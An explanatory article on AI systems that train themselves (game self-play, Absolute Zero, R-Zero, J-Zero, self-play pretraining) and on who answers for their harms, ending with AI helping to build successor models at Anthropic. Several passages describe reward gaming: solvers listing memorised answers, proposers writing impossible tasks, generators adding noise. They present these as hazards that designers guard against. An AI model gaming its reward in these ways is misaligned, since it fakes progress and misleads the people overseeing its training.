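# AI systems that train themselves, and who answers for what they do

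## What does it mean for an AI system to train itself?

A self-training system is an AI system that learns wholly or mainly from tasks, answers or experience it produced itself. Most software does not learn; it follows instructions that programmers wrote, and changes only when someone edits them. Ordinary AI systems learn from material that people made or labelled, such as e-mails that users have flagged as spam. A self-training system may instead set itself problems, attempt them, and learn from the attempts that a checking program accepts. The approach works best in games, mathematics and programming, where a machine can easily check an answer, and researchers are trying to extend it to tasks that have no such check.

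Self-training matters outside computer science because it affects who should answer for a system's mistakes. If ordinary software wrongly refuses someone a loan, somebody wrote the rule it applied. With a self-trained system, there may be nobody who wrote the rule or chose the examples behind it. People still made many decisions along the way, and much of the disagreement about who should answer for the mistake is about which decisions those were and what the people making them could have known.

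### One loan decision, made three ways

Suppose a lender refuses a loan to a freelance translator who would in fact have repaid it.

The lender might be using a written program, meaning software whose rules were all written by a person. One line rejects any applicant whose debt payments exceed 40% of last month's income, as the translator's did after a slow month. An investigator can find that line, see who wrote it, and ask that person why it uses one month of income instead of twelve. Anyone who can read the program can also tell which other applicants a correction would affect. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a non-binding interpretation of the EU's AI Act, draws a similar boundary by excluding software that only executes "rules defined solely by natural persons" from the Act's definition of AI.

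Or the lender might gather its old loan files, have staff mark each one "repaid" or "defaulted", and train a model on them. Suppose the model is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations. The results depend on weights, which the *Glossary* from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, defines as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output. Training sets these weights. The model predicts whether a past borrower repaid, and the training program compares the prediction with the file and adjusts the weights in the direction that would have made the prediction better. After enough adjustments, the predictions become useful on files that were not used in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes the result as a model that discovers its own patterns in the data instead of having a programmer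 code them by hand.

No single line in this model makes it refuse freelancers. The rule, if that is still the word, lies in the combined effect of all the weights, and an investigator learns very little by reading them one at a time. (A person can read a small scorecard with a dozen weights.) But the training examples still exist, and they record what real borrowers did. As Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, such files are flawed because a lender finds out who repays only among the people it accepted. If the lender had usually turned freelancers away, the files contain hardly any, and the investigator has a plausible explanation for the error, supported by real records.

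Lenders can fill that gap with perhaps the simplest form of self-training. Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019) describe the standard loop in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*. The lender trains a model on accepted applicants, uses it to predict what the refused ones would have done, adds its most confident predictions to the training data as if they were facts, retrains the model, and repeats the process. Predictions that a system produces and then treats as correct are called pseudo-labels. Refused applicants differ from accepted ones, so the model's predictions about them are unreliable from the start, and errors carry over from each round to the next. The translator may now be assessed by a model that has learned from hundreds of "defaults" by freelancers who never received a loan. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi and colleagues tested such methods on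 loans that a lender had granted at random and found only modest room for improvement.

A lender could go further and train on simulated applicants. In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) built a simulated lending market of 24,000 people, starting from a real income dataset. Their lender learns by reinforcement learning, or trial and error. It approves or refuses each loan and receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring decisions more likely. The reward is the interest if the borrower repays, a loss equal to the whole loan if the borrower defaults, and zero if the lender refuses. The simulator determines who repays by a random draw, using a default probability hidden from the lender. The lender's decisions also influence who applies next.

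People wrote that reward, and it implies a kind of lending rule. At 10% interest, a single loan makes money on average only if the chance of default is below one in eleven, a cut-off nobody had to specify. But the reward does not determine how the trained lender will behave. Palit and colleagues ran two learning methods on the same profit-only reward. One performed like a lender that approves everybody, with a cumulative profit of about 1.1 million in the simulation's money. The other took account of how applicants respond to being approved or refused, and made about 7.5 million. When the researchers had the more profitable method also aim for equal approval rates among creditworthy men and women, between 15 and 26% of each group never received a loan and women gradually stopped applying, although nobody had programmed that pattern.

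If this lender had refused the translator, the rule would again be in the weights, but those weights would have come from training on invented people. An investigator could still examine the reward and the simulator. For instance, the experiments give each person a fixed chance of default, which is probably more realistic for a salaried clerk than for a freelancer. The fault might lie in that assumption, or in the path that training happened to take, since the same reward produced two such different lenders.

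Correcting the error is also harder. Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, a study of AI agents in credit pipelines, points out that banking supervisors expect a change to come with a cause, a test result, an approver and a way to reverse it. An edit to written instructions can meet all four requirements, but a weight update is continuous and can't be separated into identifiable changes.

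The verifier is the program or rule that decides, during training, whether an answer counts as correct. In arithmetic it compares the model's answer with the known one; in programming it runs the code. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) reserve the word for checkers with some guarantee of being right, and call learned scorers "judges". The distinction matters because a system that trains against a fallible judge can learn to get higher scores without getting better at the task.

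### Before release and after it

The term "self-learning" conflates two largely unrelated properties of an AI system: where its training material came from and when, if ever, it stops learning.

The simulated lender could learn everything from its own trial and error and then have its weights frozen on the day of release, so the translator would get the same answer in June as in March. Conversely, a model that retrains every night on the latest repayments keeps changing, even though all its examples come from real borrowers. Continual learning is learning that goes on after a system has gone into use. The AI Act calls this "adaptiveness", and the European Commission explains that an adapted system may give different results from its earlier self for the same input. Under the Act, a system can count as AI with or without adaptiveness.

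The two properties create different problems for anyone checking such a system. Self-made training data makes it hard to say why the system behaves as it does. With continual learning, the system may have changed between making a decision and being inspected. A system can have both problems at once, and both properties are active areas of research. Chen and colleagues sort 340 of the papers they reviewed under improvement during a training phase and 393 under improvement during use. The second figure includes systems whose weights never change, but which rewrite their own instructions, tools or stored notes. In a middle case, very common in commercial products, the developer collects feedback after release, retrains the model, and decides when to issue the new version as an update.

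The terms in this field do not have settled meanings. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026), for example, reserves "self-training" for the pseudo-label loop over a fixed pool of cases and uses "recursive self-improvement" for a system that rewrites its own procedure for improving.

### Five inputs

Claims that a system learned "without human involvement" are easier to assess if readers ask separately whether people supplied the starting model, the tasks, the correct answers, and the scoring rule, and whether people decided to release or update the system.

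*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), whose subtitle describes reasoning "with Zero Data", is a good test case. Its language model invents small programming puzzles, tries to solve them, and learns from the results. This is a form of self-play, in which a system sets itself opponents or tasks. No person wrote any of the puzzles or answers. Here is how it compares with two of the loan systems.

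| Input | Model trained on repayment records | Simulated lender of Palit and colleagues | Puzzle-solver of Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Blank model; staff choose the type | Small blank network of the researchers' design | Existing language model, already trained by others |
| Tasks | Real applicants whom the lender accepted | Applicants from a simulator people wrote; the lender's decisions affect who returns | The model proposes them |
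| Correct answers | Borrowers' actual repayments | The simulator's random draws | A Python interpreter runs the code |
| Scoring rule | People choose it | People choose it | People choose it |
| Release or update | The lender's staff | Researchers; no real applicant ever met it | Researchers |

So "zero data" is accurate for two of the five rows. The starting model in particular is a large human contribution, because language models get their basic abilities from enormous collections of text, most of it written by people. The starting model also affected how much self-training helped. When Zhao and colleagues applied the same self-training to coding models of three sizes, the smallest gained 5.7 points on their tests and the largest gained 13.2.

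Each row is a matter of degree. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe five levels. At the first, a person provides an answer or judgment for every training example. At the second, people's judgments go into a reusable scorer, which then marks any number of new attempts. At the third, the reward comes from a source other than human judgment, such as the outcome of running a program or the agreement among a model's own answers. At the fourth, the tasks also arise during learning. At the fifth, which the survey presents as an idealised loop, tasks, scoring and model develop together, while people set only the aims and safety limits and keep an independent watch. Yang and colleagues say that human intent remains essential even at this level. They also warn that automatic scoring does not mean people are uninvolved, since a machine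 may be comparing each attempt with an answer that an expert wrote.

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) grades methods in a similar way, by whether people provide the questions, the answers or the supervision. Neither scheme measures how good or safe a system is. A higher level means one fewer human check, as *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) observes of robots that generate their own experience. Somebody who marks ten thousand loan files by hand has ten thousand chances to notice that the freelancers are missing. Automating that job removes those chances unless someone adds another check.

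The last row has changed the least. Chen and colleagues find that, in nearly all the work they survey, a machine produces the training signal, while people still audit the outcomes and control what goes into use.

### Three ways of answering for harm

People who supply these inputs may have to answer for the result in several ways. They may be accountable, meaning they must explain what happened and face consequences for it. They may be morally responsible, meaning it is appropriate to blame or praise them. They may also be liable, which here mainly means they have a legal duty to compensate for harm.

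In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg while a safety driver, whose job was to take over if the car failed, sat inside. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) traces what followed. The safety driver received a criminal sentence for endangerment, while prosecutors said the company was not criminally liable, so public accountability fell on one individual. Uber's self-driving unit settled the family's civil claim out of court, with no ruling on what the company owed. Blame is a separate question from public accountability and compensation. Porter and colleagues accept that the driver was negligent, but they also point to earlier failures to build enough protection into the car and to maintain a proper safety culture.

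Self-training can make it hard to hold anyone responsible for a harm. According to Porter and colleagues, a person is morally responsible for an event only if they helped cause it, acted voluntarily, and could have foreseen the consequences. To deserve blame, the person must also have fallen short of a duty. Liability can require less, because strict liability does not depend on the defendant having been careless. Porter and colleagues adopt the standard view that an AI system is neither a moral agent nor a legal person, so it can be neither morally responsible nor liable. That leaves the developer, which builds and trains the system, and the deployer, which puts it to use. If neither could have foreseen what the system would learn, there may be a harm for which someone ought to be responsible but no one fairly can be. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

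Three questions about self-training systems follow. The first is how they differ in practice from written programs and from models that people taught by example. The second is why they are so hard to audit, which means checking a system against a stated standard with evidence another party can examine. The third is who should answer for the harm they do.

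## How does a system learn without human examples?

A system with no human examples to copy needs a way to tell better attempts from worse ones. It also needs problems of the right difficulty, because it learns little from problems it always solves or never solves. Self-play in board games provides both with almost no extra work. Much of the later research has looked for substitutes in fields without fixed rules, but these become less reliable as the tasks become more open-ended.

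### Games, where the rules keep the score

AlphaGo Zero, which the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017, learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. At each turn, a search program explored possible continuations, guided by a neural network that estimated which moves were promising and who was ahead. When the game ended, the rules determined the winner. Training then adjusted the network's weights to bring its estimates closer to the actual result and its suggested moves closer to those the search had favoured. The improved network strengthened the next search, which produced better games to learn from. After three days of training, the program won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

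AlphaZero extended the procedure to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it was given only the rules, began with random moves, and within 24 hours played chess, shogi and Go better than any human. It also beat a world-champion program in each game. The strongest earlier chess and shogi programs had relied on rules of thumb that people wrote for each game. AlphaZero used the same method for all three games, but according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), each game needs its own trained network, and one trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

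The rules of Go determine who won, however strange the play was. The learner also plays against itself, so its opponent is always about as strong as it is and the games stay instructive. A lender has neither advantage. Nobody can work out from the rules of lending whether the translator would have repaid the loan.

### Coding puzzles, with an interpreter as verifier

Programming is closer to a game, because a computer can run a program and record the output. Zhao and colleagues used this to build Absolute Zero, in which a single language model writes tasks as the proposer and attempts them as the solver. Each task consists of a program, an input, and the program's output for that input. For example, if the program adds up the odd numbers in a list and the input is 3, 4, 5, the output is 8.

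A round of training goes like this:

1. The proposer receives a handful of earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different. It produces a program and an input, but no answer.
2. A Python interpreter, the software that executes code written in the Python language, runs the program. The system throws the task away if the program crashes, returns nothing, uses a forbidden module, or gives different results on two runs. Otherwise the interpreter's output becomes the correct answer.
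3. The system hides one part of the task, and the solver tries to supply it.
4. The interpreter checks the solver's answer.
5. Training adjusts the model's weights using the rewards from both roles. Valid tasks join the collection from which later rounds draw.

The collection started with one trivial program, which returns its input unchanged, and the model wrote everything after that.

The reasoning required depends on which part is hidden. The solver has to trace the program step by step to find a missing output, and work backwards to find a missing input. Any input that gives the right output counts, so the list 1, 7 would be as correct as 3, 4, 5. In one attempt that Zhao and colleagues reproduce, the solver tried several lists before it found one that worked, and its answer was accepted even though the proposer had written a different list.

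When the program is missing, the solver sees a short description and half of a set of input-output pairs, and has to write a program that fits them. The interpreter then tests that program on the other half, because otherwise the solver could succeed with a program that merely lists the answers it was shown.

The basic reward for the solver is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. The solver attempts each new task eight times, and if *s* is the share of right answers, the proposer receives:

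reward = 1 − *s* if *s* lies between 0 and 1; reward = 0 if *s* is exactly 0 or exactly 1.

If the solver gets two of eight answers right, *s* is 0.25 and the proposer's reward is 0.75. If the solver gets seven right, the reward is 0.125. If it gets all eight right, or none, the reward is zero. Without the zero for no right answers, the proposer could get the highest reward by writing tasks that are impossible to solve.

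This formula gives the proposer the most reward for tasks the solver rarely gets right, although Zhao and colleagues say it favours tasks of moderate difficulty. A task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts gives the proposer a reward of 0.875, while one that it gets right four times gives only 0.5.

A wrong but properly formatted answer scores −0.5 instead of 0, and a badly formatted one scores −1. The training program also compares each reward with the average for the same role and kind of task, and scales the difference by how much those rewards usually vary. An answer therefore becomes more likely only if it scored above that average, which keeps an easy kind of task from dominating the training.

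Did the self-made tasks work as well as tasks that people had collected? Zhao and colleagues compared models with seven billion weights on three sets of coding problems and six sets of mathematics problems. Their best self-trained model averaged 50.4, against 48.6 for the best model trained on human-curated tasks. In coding alone the figures were 61.6 and 61.3. But the winner and its closest rivals had different starting models, and the comparison looks less tidy once the starting model is the same:

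| Starting model | Tasks used in reinforcement learning | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 57,000 curated mathematics and science tasks | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| General model | Self-made coding puzzles | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Coding model | 22,000 curated coding tasks | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Coding model | Self-made coding puzzles | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

With the general model, human-curated tasks led to a score 1.8 points higher than self-made ones, a gap the same size as the headline margin in favor of self-made tasks. With the coding model, self-made puzzles led to a score 6.1 points higher. The best model trained only on curated mathematics averaged 44.3 in that subject, above both self-trained models. Self-made tasks seem able to roughly match curated ones at this scale, but the claim that they have overtaken them is less well supported.

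More surprisingly, the training carried over to mathematics. The two self-trained models in the table gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics, even though every puzzle they made was about code. Models trained on curated coding tasks gained an average of 0.65 points. Tracing a program step by step may exercise the same careful calculation that a mathematics problem needs, but the reason is not clear from the experiments.

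Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the procedure to test what each contributed. The general model averaged 39.8 before any of this training. It reached 45.4 when it was rewarded only for solving puzzles, not for proposing them. Training it to propose puzzles as well raised the average to 46.8. So most of the improvement came from practising on puzzles with dependable answers rather than from learning which puzzles to set. Variety mattered more than learning which puzzles to set, since the average fell to 43.8 when the proposer could no longer see earlier puzzles.

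### A majority vote in place of the interpreter

An interpreter can verify what a program returns, but it cannot verify the answer to a mathematics question written in words unless someone first turns the question into code. R-Zero, another method from the same period, does not use such a verifier. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026), which builds on R-Zero, describes it as a loop in which a challenger writes questions and a solver answers them, with no labelled data. Both start as the same language model, and they train in turn, with one fixed while the other changes.

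In R-Zero, the solver answers each question several times, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. Training rewards the solver for answers that match it. The lender did much the same with its refused applicants, but R-Zero's model also makes up the questions.

The challenger's reward comes from the same vote. If *p* is the share of attempts that gave the most common answer, then, as *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) sets out, the reward is:

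reward = 1 − 2 × |*p* − ½|.

It reaches its maximum of 1 when exactly half of the attempts agree. With eight attempts, the two methods would reward the writer of a question as follows (leaving aside R-Zero's deduction for questions that resemble one another):

| Number out of eight | Absolute Zero, if this many answers are correct | R-Zero, if this many share the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
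| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

In the last two columns, Absolute Zero counts correct answers while R-Zero counts answers that agree, and this difference matters more than the numbers. Suppose five of R-Zero's eight attempts at a question make the same mistake and the other three are right. The wrong answer becomes the pseudo-label, and training makes the right answer less likely next time. Voting helps only when correct answers agree more often than wrong ones do. That is reasonable to expect on questions the solver can handle, but the challenger's reward favours questions on which half the attempts disagree with the majority answer, so the labels are unreliable on the questions the method favours for training.

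Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, address a weakness in the formula. If the eight answers to one question split four, three and one, while four answers to another agree and the rest all differ, both questions have a top share of one half and earn the full reward. But the first question's label could easily flip if the solver tried again, so Wei and colleagues discard questions whose two leading answers are nearly tied. They also found that difficulty can be superficial. In their example, an unguided challenger added story text to a question but nothing new to solve. Their method, DiagEvo, uses a separate language model to compare failed attempts with ones that matched the label, record the recurring causes of error, and steer later questions towards them.

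In their tests of a model with four billion weights, the average score on nine standard benchmarks rose from 41.8 to 47.9 with R-Zero and to 53.5 with DiagEvo. The score for Absolute Zero, which they took from an earlier paper, was 46.9. The one-point gap between R-Zero and Absolute Zero is weak evidence, and the order was reversed on another model. Still, R-Zero's vote did better than one might expect against Absolute Zero's interpreter, which is always right about what a program returns. One possible explanation is that R-Zero practises on questions more like those in the benchmarks, which would make up for some bad labels. However, bad labels can reinforce errors from round to round, and the average score does not show where those errors ended up.

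### Tasks with no single right answer

Voting works only when answers can match. Eight essays, or eight replies to a request for advice, will all be different, so there are no matching answers to count. A model trained to judge answers can score them instead, but it then limits what the system can learn, and the system may pick up whatever style that model scores highly.

In *G-Zero*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to train models without a judge. One model, the proposer, writes a question and a hint, and a second model, the generator, answers the question without seeing the hint. The researchers then calculate how likely the generator would have been to write the same answer if it had seen the hint. The proposer gets a high reward if the hint makes that answer much less likely.

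A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and it assigns each one a probability. The reward is the average, over all tokens in the unaided answer, of

log(probability without the hint) − log(probability with the hint).

If every token had a probability of 0.5 without the hint and 0.25 with it, the result would be the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. A question should score near zero if the generator already handles it well, since a hint adds nothing, or if the question is hard and the hint is uninformative. Deductions discourage long hints and repeated questions.

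The generator then learns from pairs of answers, one written with the hint and one without. Training makes it more likely to give the hinted answer, and less likely to give the unhinted one, when it has only the question. If this works, the generator answers as though it had received the hint. Huang and colleagues report gains such as 3.74 points on AlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow instructions, and 5.21 points on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition.

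A misleading hint can earn a high reward because the reward measures how much a hint changes an answer. Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee of improvement for a simplified version of the method, but the guarantee weakens the more often the answer labeled "preferred" is really the worse one. When they train the generator, they leave out the half of the pairs with the largest shifts, mainly because extreme changes make training unstable. This may also remove some of the bad hints, but nothing in the loop checks for them directly.

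*J-Zero* keeps a judge and trains it along with the solver and the challenger. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) observe that a fixed judge stops being useful once the solver's answers are too good for it to tell apart. The solver tries to get high scores, and the challenger writes tasks on which the solver scores badly, with a deduction for repetition. The solver practises on the tasks where its scores vary most between attempts, and then the judge is trained.

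Chu and colleagues train the judge on pairs of answers in which how the answers were produced suggests which is better, because training it on its own verdicts would only reinforce its existing biases. Some pairs match the solver's answer with one from the challenger, which has been trained to set tasks but not to answer them. Others match the solver's answer to a whole task with one assembled from its answers to parts of the task. Training then adjusts the judge's weights so that it gives the supposedly better answer the higher score.

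To check how often the solver's answer was really better, Chu and colleagues had an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, compare the answers in each pair. It preferred the solver's answer to the challenger's in 87.9% of cases at first and about 66% later, as the tasks became harder. It preferred the assembled answers only 21.1% of the time in the first round, so roughly four in five of those labels were backwards. That share passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70 to 80%. Training withstood these early errors, presumably because the other pairs were still reliable.

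On three benchmarks of open-ended writing and instruction-following, J-Zero raised the average score of a model with four billion weights from 9.6 to 20.8, while R-Zero reached 12.7 and G-Zero 10.9. J-Zero also improved through all ten rounds of training, while the other two peaked in the second. On tasks with checkable answers, where one would expect R-Zero to do well, J-Zero reached 54.4 and R-Zero 49.6.

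Part of this advantage has little to do with self-training. Other researchers had already trained the judge to score answers, and neither R-Zero nor G-Zero had anything comparable. When Chu and colleagues kept that judge fixed, the open-ended average still rose to 16.4, so about 6.8 of the 11.2 points gained did not depend on training the judge inside the loop. The remaining 4.4 did, and they came from the later rounds, after the version with the fixed judge had stopped improving.

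### Two models that start with random weights

All of these language-model methods begin with a model already trained on human writing. AlphaZero learned without human examples, but it was given the rules of a game. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) ask how much two models can learn when both start with random weights and have no game to play.

One of the models, the generator, writes programs in a very small programming language. The language has eight basic instructions, which move along a row of memory cells, add or subtract one, repeat a step, and read or write a number. The researchers added ten shortcuts for common combinations. Any string of these instructions will run without failing. Each program prints a sequence of numbers between 0 and 255. The other model, the learner, tries to predict each number from those before it, much as a language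 model predicts the next word. One program the generator found prints 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, and so on, which is easy to predict once the learner has picked up the pattern of multiplying by three.

Computers store text, pictures and sound as bytes, which are numbers in this same range. The researchers could therefore test a single learner on all three, even though it had trained only on the output of the generator's programs.

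Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding the generator for sequences that the learner predicts badly, as earlier self-play research had suggested, but this fails because random numbers are as hard to predict as anything can be. A generator could earn high rewards by mixing noise into its sequences, and the learner would get nothing from them, however long it trained. Absolute Zero has some protection against this, since the interpreter rejects programs whose output varies and the proposer gets no reward for tasks the solver never solves. In Cowsik and colleagues' setup, a sequence can be impossible to learn without anything identifying it as such.

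Their replacement, the learning-progress reward, compares two directions. The first is the direction in which training on a given sequence would slightly move the learner's weights. The second is the direction in which the weights have moved overall since the halfway point of the training so far. The reward is high when the two directions are similar.

Suppose a learner has only two weights, and recent learning moved the first by 3 and the second by 1. A sequence that pulls them by 2 and 1 scores (2 × 3) + (1 × 1) = 7. A sequence that pulls them by −1 and 3 scores (−1 × 3) + (3 × 1) = 0, although its pull is stronger. The real calculation includes every weight in the learner, adjusts for each weight's usual step size, and ignores the sign of the total.

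This gives a low reward to both kinds of useless sequence. A sequence whose pattern the learner has already mastered hardly changes the learner. Noise changes it in a direction unrelated to what it has been learning, because the effects of noise do not add up to a consistent change. Sequences get a high reward when they are still unfamiliar but extend something the learner has begun to learn.

The name is slightly misleading because the reward does not measure progress on the new sequence itself. Cowsik and colleagues also tried rewarding the drop in the learner's prediction error on a sequence after training on it, but this worked less well. They measured error on English web text in bits per byte, where lower is better and 8 is the score for guessing evenly among all 256 values. In small models, the chosen reward gave 5.34, while rewarding the actual drop in error gave 7.40, partly because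 some of those runs went badly wrong. Random programs with no generator gave 7.75. Reversing the reward, so that the generator favoured the worst sequences, gave 10.62, which is worse than guessing.

One of these comparisons does not fit the theory well. When the researchers shuffled the rewards so that each program received another program's score, the error on text was 5.96, which is worse than 5.34 but far better than random programs achieved. A fair part of the benefit must therefore come from the rest of the procedure, perhaps from storing old programs, altering them slightly and reusing them.

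Within just 512 rounds, the generator had written programs that print Fibonacci numbers (in which each number is the sum of the two before it), powers, and quadratic and cubic sequences. For comparison, the researchers drew 164 million programs at random and found only simple arithmetic sequences.

More unexpected is what happened on natural data. As the researchers spent more computing power on self-play, the learners became steadily better at predicting text, pictures, melodies and recorded speech that they had never trained on. (The researchers did look at scores on text and DNA when choosing settings such as the learning rate, so natural data had some indirect influence.) The improvement followed a power law,

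error = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−α),

in which *C* is the amount of computing, *E* is a floor that more computing does not lower, *A* is a constant, and α determines how quickly the error approaches the floor. For text α was 0.123, which means that ten times the computing removes about a quarter of the error above the floor. For melodies it was 0.249, and the same increase removes a little over two-fifths.

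These rates are similar to published ones for models that train directly on natural data, and in several cases higher. But α measures how fast a model improves, not the level it reaches. Cowsik and colleagues explain the result by dividing what a model learns into two parts. Some regularities, such as repetition, nesting and copying, appear in nearly all data, and a learner can pick them up from programs. Other information, such as how to spell a word or which city is a capital, is specific to a particular world. Self-play cannot supply it, so the lowest loss a self-trained learner can reach is higher.

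Results from a more specialised approach fit this account. Learners trained on sequences from random grammars, artificial data designed to have the nested structure of language, did better than the self-play learners on text and computer code but worse on pictures, music and speech.

The self-play learners could also infer a new rule from examples without any change to their weights. The researchers showed one of them pairs of numbers, each pair followed by its sum, with totals wrapping back to 0 after 255. At first it produced common values, and then it copied numbers from earlier examples. After about four examples it got the lower half of the sum's binary digits right, and after about eight it got the upper half right as well.

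Self-play might be most useful as preparation for training on real data. When Cowsik and colleagues trained a model on real sound recordings after self-play, it finished learning after 320 million bytes, compared with 496 million for a model that began with random weights. For pictures, the figures were 421 and 588 million. The two kinds of model ended up almost equally good, and the comparison doesn't count the self-play itself. All of these models had fewer than 25 million weights, compared with seven billion in the main Absolute Zero experiments, so nobody yet knows whether the trend continues at the sizes people use.

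## Which decisions do people still make?

People shaped even the self-play learners that started from random weights. Cowsik and colleagues picked the generator's reward after trying several at small scale. They relied on web text and DNA to choose settings because the loop itself gave them no obvious way to tell good settings from bad ones. (A low error on self-made sequences may only mean that the sequences are easy.)

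Zhao and colleagues describe the approach behind Absolute Zero as self-improvement "entirely without human intervention". That fairly describes the loop once it is running, but they first wrote the prompts, the rewards and the rules for valid puzzles. For instance, they excluded programs with random output because these would have complicated the verifier. To save computing, they ran each program only twice to check for randomness, so a program whose output rarely varies could pass.

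Their choice of starting model probably mattered more than any of these. A coding model with seven billion weights gained 10.2 points from the procedure, while Llama 3.1, a general model of similar size, gained only 3.2. Training on curated problems raised Llama's score slightly more, by 4.5 points.

Here is what people and machines contributed to four self-training systems:

| Input | AlphaZero | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | Self-play pretraining |
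|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Untrained network that people designed | Language model trained on human text | Language model trained on human text | Two untrained networks that people designed |
| Tasks | Its own games, under rules people supplied | Its own puzzles, of three kinds people defined | Its own questions, with a deduction for repetition | Its own programs, in a language people chose and extended |
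| Correct answers | The rules of the game | A Python interpreter, for programs with repeatable output | The model's most common answer | The numbers each program prints |
| Scoring rule | People chose to reward winning | People wrote the rewards for proposing and solving | People wrote the formula that favours split votes | People picked the reward after trying several |
| Release or update | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers |

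Machines do most of the work in the second and third rows, but people still set the limits. R-Zero has no outside check on its answers because its designers decided to trust a majority vote. If the vote entrenches a mistake, that mistake traces back to their decision, even though nobody chose it.

### AI systems that help to build their successors

A small team can describe any of these research systems in one paper, but a commercial model takes thousands of separate pieces of work, and AI systems now do a growing share of them. This is self-training in a looser sense, because the model writes code and runs experiments used to build its successor, whether or not the successor learns from anything the model produced.

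The end point is usually called recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better version of itself, which then designs a better one again. Some companies apply the term whenever AI helps improve a model, while others reserve it for a fully autonomous process, according to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. By the looser definition, it has been happening for years, since developers use one generation of models to help write the code for the next.

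The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, because it counts lines and ignores their quality. The 80% figure has a similar weakness as a measure of who makes the decisions, because an engineer can specify in one sentence what a thousand lines of code must do.

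In September Anthropic tried to measure the decisions more directly. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of research that AI performs, the oversight of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer), and the use of computing power. Claude "leads" 26% of the company's model research and development, up from under 1% in February, meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. It is at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, and does none of it with full autonomy.

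These estimates of how much work Claude does rest partly on Claude's own judgement. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work logs, messages and documents, and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of automation. Grading errors alone can't easily explain the steep rise since February, but the exact share is less reliable.

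OpenAI has published less, but its disclosures point the same way. An employee told Scribner (*What "RSI" means*, 2026) that the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models. AI systems run the experiments and correct much of the work, while people decide which experiments to run. OpenAI also announced an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated "researcher" by March 2028.

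### How much faster does the work go?

These figures don't show whether automation speeds up model improvement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated that question at Anthropic between August and October 2026. It examined internal data on test scores, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

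That estimate rests mainly on an index that combines many test scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent growth, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

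METR's staff are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. They guess, with what they call substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would still be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Some of the public evidence also depends on unreleased Anthropic models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump. A doubling is therefore METR's best judgement from evidence few others have seen, and a much smaller speed-up remains possible.

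### What people direct and what they only approve

Accountability depends more on which decisions people still make than on speed. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's staff concluded AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. People still direct that work. At OpenAI they also decide which experiments the AI systems run, and at Anthropic they write the high-level prompts for the tasks Claude leads.

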